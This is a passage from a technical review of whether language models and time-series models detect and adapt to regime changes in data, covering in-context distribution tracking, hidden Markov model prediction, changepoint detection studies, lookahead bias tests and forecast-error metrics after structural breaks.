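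At the start of a list, the model's forecast is spread almost evenly over all the numbers. After about 100 numbers from one regime, it closely matches the true distribution. Sarfati and colleagues point out that 100 draws are too few to show a smooth bell curve, and infer that the model has a prior expectation of normally distributed data. Training on text has thus given the model an expectation about the shape of a distribution, but this doesn't imply that it also has expectations about whether the distribution will change.

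In the main experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the later ones had a mean of 700, both with a spread of 100. After the switch, the mean of the forecast moved quickly to 700, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. It is unclear whether that means 150 numbers or 300. The paper elsewhere counts two tokens per number, one for the number and one for the comma, but the same figure plots the data by number.

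The researchers also recorded the model's activations, the values a network computes at each layer, for steady lists with nine different means and for steady lists with different spreads. Reduced to a few dimensions, the activations formed two smooth curves, one along which the mean varied and one along which the spread varied. After the switch, the activations moved from the region for a mean of 300 to the region for 700, passing through states that go with a wide forecast. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, picked the right mean out of the nine with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. These results are good evidence that the model represents the current distribution.

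*Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), a blog post, reproduced the study's main result, with the same fast change in the mean, the same slower return of the spread and the same path through the activations. It could not reproduce one set of figures, on how well probes for intermediate means can be interpolated, even with the original code, but this does not affect the result on the switch. Sarfati and colleagues also found similar curves in other Llama models and in two other families, LFM and OLMo, but only with steady lists, so the evidence on how a model reacts to a switch comes from a single small model.

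### An observer that never expects change

Sarfati and colleagues compared Llama with an "ideal observer" that treats the whole list as draws from one normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. When n numbers have arrived since the switch, this observer forecasts approximately

mean = (300 × 1,000 + 700 × n) / (1,000 + n)

spread = √(100² + 400² × 1,000n / (1,000 + n)²)

After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and 100 with a mean of 700, the mean of all the numbers is 370,000 / 1,100, or 336. Their variance has two parts. The scatter within each regime contributes 100², or 10,000. The gap between the two means contributes about 13,200, which is 400² multiplied by the share of old numbers and the share of new ones. The overall standard deviation is therefore about 152. Llama moves to 700 far sooner than this running average does, and Sarfati and colleagues rightly conclude that it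 isn't averaging everything it has read.

The comparison shows little more than that, because this observer has a hazard rate of zero and so is ideal only when regimes never change. After a switch, nearly any forecaster that gives old numbers less weight will beat it, even one that has no representation of change. The fading average is one example. With a forgetting factor of 0.97, the old regime's share of the weight is q = 0.97ⁿ after n new numbers. The mean is then 700 − 400q, and the spread is √(100² + 400² × q(1 − q)).

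| Numbers since the switch | No-change observer, mean | No-change observer, spread | Fading average, mean | Fading average, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 304 | 108 | 405 | 202 |
| 50 | 319 | 131 | 613 | 193 |
| 100 | 336 | 152 | 681 | 131 |
| 150 | 352 | 168 | 696 | 108 |
| 300 | 392 | 196 | 700 | 100 |

The fading average reproduces the pattern that Sarfati and colleagues saw in Llama. Its mean moves quickly, while its spread more than doubles and takes longer to settle. After 100 numbers, the mean has covered 95% of the distance to its new value, but the spread is still 31% too wide. With a factor of 0.97, the spread settles after about 150 numbers. With a factor of 0.985, the same changes would take about 300, so a fading average is consistent with either reading of the token count.

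Favouring recent data and representing change both help a forecaster after a switch, but they are different abilities. A forecaster with a fixed preference for recent data weights each number only by its age, while one that represents change, like the run-length method, drops old numbers only when there is evidence of a change. The difference should be visible in a stable period. With a discount factor of 0.97, the forecast mean would keep varying by about 12 points around the true value, however long the regime had lasted. A forecaster that used all 1,000 numbers would be off by only about 3 points. The size of this error just before the switch would therefore be a better test of whether a model represents change than how quickly it responds afterwards.

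Llama also adapted slowly compared with a forecaster that allows for change. Such a forecaster might assume a 0.001 probability of change at each step and, after a change, consider every number from 0 to 999 equally likely. A first new number of 700 is about 750 times as probable after a change as under the old regime, which raises the probability of a change to 43%. A second number near 700 would make a change almost certain. The forecaster would then only have to estimate the new regime, and after 20 numbers it would forecast a spread of about 108. Llama took 150 or 300 numbers to settle, compared with about 100 when it started with no earlier numbers. This suggests that the old numbers kept affecting its forecasts well after the switch, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

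Sarfati and colleagues interpret the wide forecast after the switch as doubt about what the data represent. It could also be a blend of the two regimes, like the forecast of the fading average. A blend would have two humps, at 300 and 700, while a forecaster in doubt would spread its probability over the whole range. An even blend has a mean of 500 and a spread of 224. A single bell curve with the same mean and spread gives 500 more than three times as much probability, but plots of the mean and spread over time cannot show this difference.

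Another experiment in the paper makes the blend more plausible. The researchers took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and shifted them halfway toward those for 700. Moving along the curve they had found produced a forecast with a mean near 500 and a spread near 100. Moving in a straight line, which mixes the two sets of activations, produced a much wider forecast. A network that simply mixed old and new internal states after a switch might therefore produce wide forecasts without computing any uncertainty.

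### Ten segments

In a longer test, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama ten segments of 1,000 numbers each, alternating between the two regimes. Llama responded faster to later switches, and both its forecasts and its activations moved more directly between the regimes. The researchers call this "early evidence" that the model learns how the regimes themselves behave.

The paper's appendix text gives the second regime's spread as 300, but the figure caption gives it as 100. The caption is very likely right, because the researchers present the test as an extension of the earlier experiment, where the spread was 100. Also, with a mean of 700 and a spread of 300, about one number in six would exceed 999 and the researchers would have had to cut it down to fit, so the data would no longer form a bell curve. The difference matters because if the true spread were 300, a wide forecast after every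 other switch would be correct.

The speed-up is evidence against a fixed preference for recent data. At the end of a segment, a fading average with a factor of 0.97 gives all earlier segments together less than a trillionth of the weight. It would therefore respond to the ninth switch as it did to the first. If the speed-up is reliable, numbers from more than 1,000 places back must still affect Llama's forecasts.

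They may do so through retrieval. Only the first of the nine switches leads to a regime the model has not seen before. At each later switch, attention can find an earlier segment from the returning regime (mean 300 or 700), and the model can reuse the forecast that worked there. An ideal forecaster would also gain from already knowing both regimes. A single 700 after a run of numbers near 300 would then multiply the odds of a change by about 3,000 instead of 750, raising the probability to 75% instead of 43%. The forecaster also wouldn't need to estimate the mean and spread again. Neither the retrieval nor these gains require a change in the hazard rate.

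A better estimate of the hazard rate is very unlikely to have produced the speed-up, because the two regimes differ too much. If a forecaster came to expect a change every 1,000 numbers instead of every 10,000, its initial odds of a change would be ten times higher. But a single typical number after the switch raises the odds by much more than a factor of ten, so the forecaster would detect the change about one number sooner at most.

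A better experiment would never repeat a regime, giving every segment a new mean. If the response still became faster, retrieval could not explain it. The segments should also vary in length, so that a model cannot learn to predict a switch every 1,000 numbers.

Varying the hazard rate between prompts would test whether the model learns how often changes occur. Two prompts could end with the same 200 numbers from one regime, followed by the same switch. Before those numbers, the first prompt would contain a change every 50 numbers and the second would contain none. A fading average would respond almost identically to both. A model that had learned the hazard rate should hedge more in the first prompt and revise its forecast sooner after the switch. The LSTM of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues showed such a difference, but it was trained on both kinds of episode.

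The regimes in this experiment should also be close together. After a move from 300 to 350, each number multiplies the odds that a change has occurred by only 1.13 on average. An ideal forecaster who knows both levels would need about 55 numbers to conclude that a change was more likely than not if the hazard rate were 0.001, and about 31 if it were 0.02, a difference large enough to measure.

### Hidden states that switch back and forth

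Hidden Markov models offer a setting where the hazard rate, the probability of a regime change at each step, is known. In these models, an unseen state produces each observation and may switch at every step. For example, a bridge on a friend's route may sometimes close for repairs. An observer doesn't see the bridge and only notes whether the friend arrives early or late. The probability of an early arrival depends on whether the bridge is open, and the bridge opens or closes with a fixed probability each day. Each period in one state is a regime, and each switch is a regime change. The switching probabilities never change, so past regimes eventually return.

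Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on 234 such settings. For each one they generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols and asked how well the models predicted the next symbol as the prompt grew from 4 symbols to the full length. The settings differed in the number of states and symbols, in randomness, and in how long a state tends to last. Dai and colleagues measure this persistence with λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of switching probabilities. With two states that are equally likely to switch, λ₂ = 1 − 2H, where H is the hazard rate. The values in the study then correspond to these regimes:

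| λ₂ | Hazard rate | Average length of a regime | Regimes in 2,048 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 512 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 8 | 256 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 40 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 200 | 10 |

The benchmark was the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden states when given the true parameters. The language models came close to its accuracy when states switched quickly and the data contained little randomness. They also did better than Baum–Welch, the classic method for estimating a hidden Markov model from data. When states switched more slowly, at settings of 0.95 and 0.99, the models needed much longer prompts to come as close to Viterbi, and with a lot of randomness they often did not. The number of states made no difference when the randomness stayed the same.

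The good results with fast switching require little or no tracking of regimes. Suppose that each of two states produces its own symbol 80% of the time and the other state's symbol 20% of the time. When switching is fast (λ₂ = 0.5), a forecaster who repeats the last symbol is right 59% of the time. No forecaster can do better, because the state changes so often that the latest symbol always outweighs all the earlier ones. When switching is slow (λ₂ = 0.99), repeating the last symbol is right 68% of the time, while a forecaster who always knew the current state would be right 80% of the time. To approach 80%, a forecaster must combine evidence from many symbols but discard that evidence after a switch. Dai and colleagues also show that when switching is fast, a forecast from the latest symbol alone does nearly as well as Viterbi.

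Long-lasting regimes are thus the hard case, and regimes in forecasting usually last a long time. A monthly series that changes regime every ten years on average has a hazard rate of 1/120, or a λ₂ of about 0.98 with two states. A prompt of 2,048 months would cover 170 years and contain only about 17 regimes. Most real series are much shorter, so they offer few changes to learn from.

The slow progress is partly due to the difficulty of the problem. Viterbi was also less accurate where the language models did poorly, even though it was given the true settings and they had to learn them from the prompt. Viterbi is not quite the best possible forecaster, because it uses only the single most probable sequence of states, while the best forecast weights all possible sequences.

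Two tests on animal behaviour show the same contrast. In one, the models predicted the choices of seven mice that had to turn a wheel toward a visual stimulus. With more than 1,000 trials in the prompt, their average accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 82.2% for a hidden Markov model designed by neuroscientists. In the other, the models predicted the choices of rats that were learning which side gave a reward while the chance of reward on each side gradually drifted. Longer prompts helped very little, and the models did much worse than a specialised program. It is hard to tell whether the drift or the rats' learning caused the poor results.

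### Which method the models use

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) followed up these results in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* by asking which procedure produces the forecasts. They compared twelve open-weight language models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) with several known methods on 75 four-state hidden Markov models, using the exact Bayesian forecast instead of Viterbi as the benchmark. The models again approached the benchmark in many settings as the prompts grew longer, but no single method matched the language models' forecasts in every setting.

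The researchers then looked inside one model, Qwen3 1.7B. An ideal forecaster needs the posterior probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. For a model with three states, linear probes could recover these probabilities almost perfectly from the second layer onward. But a probe shows only that the information is present, so the researchers also tested whether the model uses it:

1. They ran the model on one sequence of symbols, and separately on another that implied a different hidden state.
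2. At a chosen layer, they replaced activations from the first run with those from the second, or changed them just enough for the probe to give the second sequence's probabilities.
3. They checked whether the forecast moved to the one that fits the second sequence.

In a noisy setting with persistent states, probes could already read the state probabilities from the first three layers. Replacing all the activations in those layers did not redirect the forecast, but replacing them in later layers did. A different model, OLMo-2-1B, made poorer forecasts, and replacing its activations had no effect on them, even though probes could read the probabilities well. A model can therefore contain a good estimate of the current regime without using it to forecast.

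A weighted sum over the last few symbols, with weights fitted to the prompt so far, best explained Qwen's forecasts. In the noisy setting, the forecasts came close to this method's after 64 symbols. Altering the corresponding quantity inside the model changed the forecasts more than altering the quantities for the two rival methods did. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't carry out the optimal step-by-step inference, and that they rely on a limited window even where older symbols would improve the forecast. The experiments on activations support this less clearly than the forecasts do, because altering the ideal probabilities inside the model also redirected the output, and any good forecast from recent symbols will overlap with the ideal one.

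A limited window hurts accuracy most when regimes last long. In the example with λ₂ = 0.99, a forecaster who sees only the last four symbols would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 68% for repeating the last symbol and 80% for knowing the state. The study probably understates this problem, because its slowest random switching had λ₂ = 0.9, which with two states means regimes of about 20 steps.

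The fitted weights may also explain the ten-segment result, because they depend on the whole prompt even though each forecast uses only recent data. After a few switches, a model could have learned that numbers near 700 tend to precede other numbers near 700, and it would respond faster the next time without representing the switch itself. Weights fitted to a prompt with frequent changes would also favour the newest data more than weights fitted to a stable one. The model could therefore respond to differences in the hazard rate between prompts and appear to have learned the chance of a change. Within a single prompt, however, its memory could not grow longer while a regime lasted and then shorten abruptly after a surprise, as it does in the run-length method.

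## Whether language models can say when a change happened

The forecasts of Llama and Qwen shifted after a switch in the data, but the researchers never asked either model whether anything had changed. Detection means stating that a change occurred and when. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding every point in a series where statistical properties, such as the mean or variance, differ significantly before and after.

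Finding a break in a finished series is easier than flagging one as the data arrive. Someone with a full year of arrival times can see that the friend started arriving earlier from mid-June. On the third day after the bridge opened, an observer has only three early arrivals, which might be luck. Most of the studies below use finished series.

### Hits, false alarms and delay

Researchers count a reported date as a hit if it falls within a set distance of a true change point. Recall is the share of true changes that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are hits. A detector that makes ten reports and finds five of six changes has a recall of 83% and a precision of 50%. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which gives 0.625 here. When data points arrive one at a time, the score must also include the delay between a change and its detection,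 because a detector can shorten this delay by raising more false alarms.

The permitted distance has a large effect on the score. Lukassen and colleagues allow three data points either way. One of their series, Ireland's public debt, has only 21 annual values, so a third of possible answers would count as correct.

The usual statistical rival to a language model is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". For a finished series, the version that Lukassen and colleagues use works like this in its simplest form:

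1. Subtract the average of the whole series from every observation.
2. Add up these differences from the start, and note the running total after each observation.
3. Divide each total by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of observations.
4. Find the position where the result is furthest from zero. If it is more than 1.36 away, report a break there. In a series with no break, this happens about 5% of the time.

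Suppose the friend arrives at 5:30 on average for ten days and at 5:15 for the next ten, with a scatter of five minutes. The overall average is 5:22:30, so the running total climbs by about 7.5 minutes a day to 75, then falls back to zero. Here σ is about 9 minutes and σ√n is about 40. Dividing the peak of 75 by 40 gives about 1.9, and CUSUM reports a break after day ten. The running score with a threshold, described earlier, is the form of CUSUM for data that are still arriving.

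### Six transitions in the price of Bitcoin

The most direct test of a language model as a detector uses Bitcoin prices. In *Adaptive Memory for LLM-Based Time Series Analysis* (Bhagat, 2026), a preprint posted in March, Mudbari and Bhagat divided hourly data from 2017 to 2024 into regimes by hand, with names such as "Crypto Winter". They then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the current regime was intact, in transition or over. The prompt contained the regime's name, start date and expected features, a summary of the last 30 days of prices, and recent news.

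The language model recognised 3 of 6 transitions and raised no false alarms. CUSUM found 5, and two other statistical methods found 2 and 1. The language model did best on the start of the pandemic and the bear market that began in December 2021, which both came with dramatic news. It missed the quiet recovery that began in April 2019.

Six transitions are too few to show whether the model or CUSUM detects changes better. The model caught 3 of the 6, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%, so it might catch anywhere from a small minority of changes to a large majority. CUSUM caught 5, and its interval, from about 36% to almost 100%, overlaps much of the model's.

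The two methods also had different tasks. Mudbari and Bhagat queried the model only on the known transition dates and, to check for false alarms, 30 days before each one. CUSUM ran over the whole series and had to find the transition dates itself. *Can AI Remember the Market?*, Mudbari's blog post about the study, gives no false-alarm rate for CUSUM, so its 83% may have come with many false alarms. The model's lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because a model with a 10% chance of a false alarm at each check would still pass six independent checks 53% of the time. If queried daily, such a model would raise about 36 false alarms a year.

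On the day of a transition, the last 30 days of prices all belong to the old regime, so they can't reveal the change. A correct answer must therefore depend on the news, a hand-made label dated after the real change, or the model's memory of what happened next. The price series also probably includes duplicates, because Mudbari and Bhagat report 79,920 hourly observations over eight years, which contain only 70,128 hours.

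Knowing the regime did not help with forecasting. Every method was close to chance at predicting whether the price would be higher or lower in 24 hours, with accuracies from 47.1% to 51.3%. The language model with the current regime's name and features in its prompt had the lowest accuracy, although the differences are too small to be reliable.

### Dividing the work between statistics and language models

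Lukassen and colleagues use statistical methods to date changes and a language model only to explain them. Ten detection methods each propose change points, and a program groups proposals that lie close together. A group counts as a change if enough methods (five, for example) contributed to it. The language model then receives the date, the size and direction of the change, and a description of the data, and names a likely cause.

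They tested this on seven series with one well-documented break each, such as the fall in Japan's nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster. The vote found six of the seven breaks and raised four false alarms, while a program that chose a single method for each series found three and raised one. The language models did not contribute to this gain. They were used to explain the breaks, and three models together named the right cause in 10 of 18 attempts, according to another language model that acted as judge. The rate of getting both the date and the cause right rose from 14% to 48%. Much of that rise came from the better detection, which gave the models twice as many breaks to explain.

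*TSRBench* (2026), a set of reasoning tests on time series, also includes a statistical rule for change points, because a language model may find them hard to infer from raw tokens. The rule flags any step where the series moves by more than two standard deviations of its step-to-step movement. This rule is crude, since in normally distributed noise it flags about one step in 22 when nothing has changed, and it can easily miss a change in trend.

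In *EvoTS-Agent* (Jiang, Langham-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads summary statistics and a plot of the data, picks promising methods from a bank of eight, and writes and runs code that applies them. It then revises the best version, tries a different approach when progress stalls, and finally combines ideas from the strongest attempts. The system keeps a revision only if it scores better on validation data with known change points.

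With GPT-5.4, the agent reached an F1 of 0.635 on recordings of honey bees' waggle dances, where it had to find when a bee switches between stages of the dance. The best single method, with settings chosen by hand, scored 0.570. The agent's score depends on the language model. It was 0.576 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell below the best single method with Claude Sonnet 5 (0.543) and GPT-4o (0.496). Jiang and colleagues do not compare the agent with an ordinary automated search over the same methods and settings, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a language model. The agent also needs labelled change points from the past, which a forecaster facing a new kind of series may not have.

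A language model can contribute more when documents describe the change. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) studied shifts in US monetary policy from 2010 to 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the minutes of 120 Federal Reserve meetings in consecutive pairs and classified each pair as showing a major pivot, an incremental move or no change. Separately, statistical methods searched 14 daily series of interest rates, inflation and other market data for breaks. The language model then checked whether the minutes from around the time of each break contained anything that might explain it.

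The answer list had 26 events, and a report within 90 days of an event counted as a hit.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading minutes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Best method using market data alone | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Both channels, best combination | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The text raised F1 by 0.14 over the best statistical method. When market data was added to the text, the model found three more events, but false alarms rose from three to seven, which left F1 unchanged. Yi and colleagues prefer a score that gives more weight to recall, on which the combination scores 0.86 and the text alone 0.79. They also statistically tested each of the model's proposals for a break in the market data, but the test rejected none of them.

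The 90-day tolerance is generous. More than 60% of all days in the fifteen years lie within 90 days of an event on the list, so the statistical methods' precision of 0.64 to 0.71 is little better than random dates might achieve. The language model did much better, with 18 of its 23 proposals falling on the exact day of an event. At most 26 of the 120 meetings are on the list, so random picks among meetings would match an event about a fifth of the time.

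Yi and colleagues describe the typical delay as zero days, which is misleading because the proposals are dated to the meeting, and the Federal Reserve normally publishes the minutes three weeks later. The prompt also in effect supplied a hazard rate, by instructing the model to expect no more than one pivot a year and to choose "incremental" when in doubt. And the Federal Reserve often announces the change outright in the minutes, as it did when it first raised interest rates after the financial crisis. Recognising an announced pivot is useful, but easier than inferring an unannounced one from noisy data. One of the statistical methods detected the rate rise during the Silicon Valley Bank crisis of March 2023, but the model missed it.

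### When a correct date may be a memory

The Bitcoin transitions, the Fukushima disaster and the Federal Reserve's pivots all happened before the tested models finished training. A model could therefore give the right date or cause because its training data described the event. Lookahead bias is the inflation of a test score that occurs when a model's training data includes the outcome.

Mudbari's blog post may contain an example of a model using knowledge of the future. To illustrate how the model explained the bear market, the post cites interest rate rises in early 2022 and the collapse of the Luna cryptocurrency in May. But the study dates the start of the bear market to December 2021 and questioned the model on the transition date. If the model gave this explanation then, it was using information from after that date. The example may be a paraphrase, since Mudbari introduces it only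 as the kind of thing the model writes.

Yi and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to draft the answer list, checked the list against official sources, and used a different model to read the minutes. This prevents a model from grading its own answers, but both models were probably trained on the same histories of Federal Reserve policy. The result also held with reworded prompts and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could have been trained on those histories too. None of these checks can show whether a model inferred its answers from the minutes or recalled them from training.

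### The Bank of Russia's fake-date tests

Researchers often try to prevent lookahead bias by telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from the Bank of Russia, checked whether models can follow this instruction. The first test works as follows:

1. Take the real economic figures for a past date. In May 2005, the lower bound of the US interest rate was 3.0%, growth was 3.6% and inflation was 3.5%.
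2. Give the model these figures, tell it that today is May 15, 2005, and forbid it to use any knowledge from after May 15, 2002. Ask for a forecast one year ahead.
3. Repeat the request with the same figures and the same ban, but tell the model that today is February 15, 2030.
4. Collect 100 forecasts from each version and compare the two distributions.

A model that follows the ban can use the same information in both versions, so its forecasts should match. If they differ, the real date has probably led the model to use knowledge it should have ignored. The three-year gap also excludes legitimate background knowledge about 2005, which matters because the model could have no such knowledge about 2030.

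The second test removes the gap by moving the ban to May 15, 2005, in both versions. The model may now use information from its training data about the economy up to that day. A difference can therefore come from lookahead bias or from what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias, the advantage of having more information about the recent past than the prompt contains. A model loses this advantage when it forecasts from dates after its training data ends, so scores on past dates may be too optimistic even without lookahead bias.

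Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on three open-weight models from 2025 (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1). They used 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and asked for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. No model passed either test. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020, which are the kinds of break a detection study would use.

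With the figures for November 2008, all three models gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one, mostly because they recognised the start of a recession. Their explanations did not always reveal this. DeepSeek-V3.1 often argued sensibly for a recession without mentioning any actual event, but when the same figures were dated 2030, it emphasised the risk of inflation more. Qwen3 was more explicit in the second test, where its inflation forecast for August 2008 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices at the end of that year.

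A model might also fail because the year in the prompt affects its forecasts for some other reason. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the ban close to the models' release dates and varied only the future date, up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they did between real and fake dates, though a few of Qwen3's changed by about as much. Even if a model had passed, it could have been using forbidden knowledge in the same way under both dates.

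These tests concern forecasts, and nobody has reported the same test for change points. But if a model cannot forecast interest rates without using what it learned about 2008, telling it to ignore the future is unlikely to make it date the crisis from the data alone.

### Leakage in time-series foundation models

Time-series foundation models have a related problem, although they learn from numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets it identified, only 6% had never been used to train any of these models. One model's test set is often another's training set, and different names for the same data make the overlap hard to spot.

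Leaving a series out of the training data does not solve the problem if the model was trained on related series from the same period. Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small transformer and tested both on the S&P 500 stock index in 2020, which was in neither version's training data. One version was trained on data that included seven other stock indices up to December 2019, and the other on data that included the same indices up to December 2020. Until the beginning of May, the version whose training data included the 2020 crash in other markets had an average error of about 190 index points, compared with 217 for the other. After that, the errors were almost the same. The seven indices made up less than 2% of the 484 training series.

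This 12% gain is modest, and it appeared in eight of ten runs. Meyer and colleagues also cite a stronger case, in which training on bus, road and rail traffic from the test period cut the error by 43% in a forecast of passenger numbers on the Madrid metro. A model can therefore seem to anticipate a break in a series it was not trained on because it learned the effects of the same shock from other series. How much this affects the large published models is still unknown.

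### What a clean test needs

In a synthetic series, the researcher sets the change points and the hazard rate, so the model cannot remember the answer and its replies can be compared with an ideal forecaster's. But synthetic numbers come without the news and documents that helped the language model in the Treasury study. Invented documents can fill this gap. Lukassen and colleagues invented a company whose user count jumped in July 2022 and hid one memo explaining the jump among 30 irrelevant documents. The system named the right cause when the memo was available, and replied that the documents did not explain the change when it was not. This is only one case, and the system was given the date of the change, but it could not have remembered the answer.

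Disguised series keep the patterns of real data but hide the names, dates and units. The disguise can fail if the shape is well known, such as the steep fall and slow recovery of air travel in the pandemic. Researchers can first ask the model to identify each series, then discard any it recognises.

For real data, series from after the knowledge cutoff offer the best protection. Meyer and colleagues require that test data for time-series foundation models be new and come entirely from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. Both conditions also suit language models, but a language model must also be unable to find later news through a search tool.

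Whatever the data, the researcher should ask the model about many ordinary days as well as the days when changes happened, reveal the series one step at a time, and compare the model with a statistical method that has the same false alarm rate. The researcher also needs far more changes than the six that the Bitcoin study had in eight years. Estimating a detection rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 independent changes, which a single series would take 128 years to produce at that pace. Using many series at once is quicker, but if the same pandemic causes the changes in all 96 series, they count as little more than one independent change.

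## How forecasts of numerical series fare after an unannounced change

Adaptation is the recovery of forecast accuracy after a change point, whether or not the forecaster detects the change. Researchers can measure it from forecasts and outcomes alone, so they can test it in both language models and time-series foundation models, which don't answer questions in words.

### What an average hides

Most benchmarks report a single error averaged over all forecasts. Regimes usually last a long time, so few forecasts come soon after a change, and a model can do very badly on those few with little effect on its average.

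Suppose a series has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its level jumps once, by 4. A simple forecaster predicts the mean of the last W values. When n new values have arrived since the jump, its expected squared error is

1 + 1/W + 16 × (1 − n/W)², for n up to W.

The 1 is the noise in the next value, 1/W is the noise left in the mean, and the last term is the square of the part of the jump that the forecast still misses. With W = 1, the forecaster repeats the last value.

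| New values since the jump | Mean of last 512 | Mean of last 4 | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 17.00 | 17.25 | 18.00 |
| 1 | 16.94 | 10.25 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 16.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 16.02 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 11.36 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 256 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Average of 10,000 forecasts with one jump | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

Sixteen values after a series jumps to a new level, the mean of the last 512 values has moved only 3% of the way there. A forecast that repeats the last value recovers after a single new observation, but in a stable period its squared error is about twice that of the long mean because it includes the last value's noise.

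The averages in the bottom row reveal little about how each method performs after the change. The mean of the last 512 values and the mean of the last four have almost the same score, but the first needs 512 observations to recover fully and the second needs four. The 512-value mean also scores 36% better overall than the last value, although it does worse in each of the 384 forecasts that follow the first new observation.

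### Error by steps since the break

A better measure is a curve that plots forecast error, averaged over many series, against the number of observations since the change. The same plot should show simple baselines, such as the last value and the mean of the last few values, and for synthetic data an ideal forecaster too. The count must include only observations available when the forecast was made. A forecast made in January for December may fail because of a break in June, but the forecaster could not have adapted to that break in January.

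Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument against universal time-series models, propose a single number instead. Their "time to recovery" is the smallest k at which

error at step k after the break ≤ average error before the break.

Adaptability needs its own measure, but if recovery means the first error below the old average, a forecaster can recover by luck. Suppose a level jumps by two standard deviations and a forecaster never changes its prediction. With normal noise, its absolute error still falls below the old average about 11% of the time, so it "recovers" after about nine steps on average. Averaging errors over many series before checking when they fall below the old average would remove most of this luck. The definition also fails when the new regime is noisier than the old one, because even a forecaster that knew the new regime perfectly would have larger errors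 than before. In that case, the fair target is that ideal forecaster's error in the new regime.

Other kinds of break need different baselines and scores. After a change in slope, a forecaster that repeats the last value is always one step behind, and one that uses the mean of the last 512 values ends up about 256 steps behind, so the comparison should include a forecaster that extends the recent trend. After a change in spread, only the width of the forecast interval shows whether a model has adapted. If the standard deviation doubles, an interval that used to contain 80% of outcomes contains 48%. If a forecaster estimates the spread from the last 512 values, its interval contains only 50% of outcomes after 16 new observations, and 69% after 256.

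In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated 300 artificial monthly series of 144 values, then generated them again from the same random seeds with one level shift in each, three times the typical standard deviation. The two versions are identical up to the shift, so any difference in forecast error must come from the shift. They varied its position and used three methods to forecast the last 18 values of both versions.

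The results follow from how much history each method uses. The seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from 12 months earlier, did worse only if the shift came within the last 12 months. If the shift came six months before the forecast, 12 of the 18 predictions would repeat values from the old level. A small neural network that reads only the last 18 values was strongly affected by shifts within those values and hardly at all by earlier ones. AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing fitted to the whole history, had a slightly higher error after any shift at least six months old, but handled a six-month-old shift far better than the other two methods. The experiment included no language model or foundation model, though it could be used to test both.

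### Language models that read the numbers

Researchers initially debated whether a language model adds anything to a numerical forecast. In 2024, Tan and colleagues studied systems that join a pretrained language model to layers trained on the series being forecast, and found that removing the language model often did not make forecasts worse. This result applies to designs of that time, not to a language model that reads numbers in a prompt and continues them, and the study did not test structural breaks.

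In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* (ACL 2025), Park, Lee and colleagues prompted GPT and Llama models to continue a series given as text. For comparison, they fitted small linear models to only the same input. They then added noise to series from the Monash collection of real data, or removed values from them, and measured the mean absolute error of the forecasts.

| Forecaster | Original data | With Gaussian noise | With missing values |
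|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.846 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 1.000 |
| DLinear-S (linear model) | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.711 |

On the original data, GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the linear model by this measure, though not by squared error, which counts large misses more heavily. Gaussian noise raised GPT-4's error by 5%, and missing values raised it by 31%. Gaussian noise raised Llama 3 8B's error by 43% but hardly changed the linear model's. GPT-4 perfectly continued simple mathematical curves scaled between 0 and 1, but adding noise with a standard deviation of just 0.001 caused much larger errors. Smoothing the input or giving the models a longer series helped only a little.

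Park and colleagues suspect that tokens are the cause. The numbers 0.499 and 0.500 are close in value but have different digits, so a tiny disturbance can change the text a lot. This would be a serious handicap after a break, when a forecaster has only a few noisy values from the new regime. The study gives a reason to expect poor adaptation but did not measure it, because it inserted no breaks. For a second group of datasets, it mostly used a single test window from each to save money, and it reported averages. None of the models is newer than 2024.

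The experiment in which Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the numbers given to Llama is more direct evidence, and it favours adaptation. Llama's forecast moved quickly to the new mean although the numbers were very noisy. Two differences from Park and colleagues' work may explain why noise did so little harm: every number was a single token, and the model only had to learn a distribution rather than continue a pattern.

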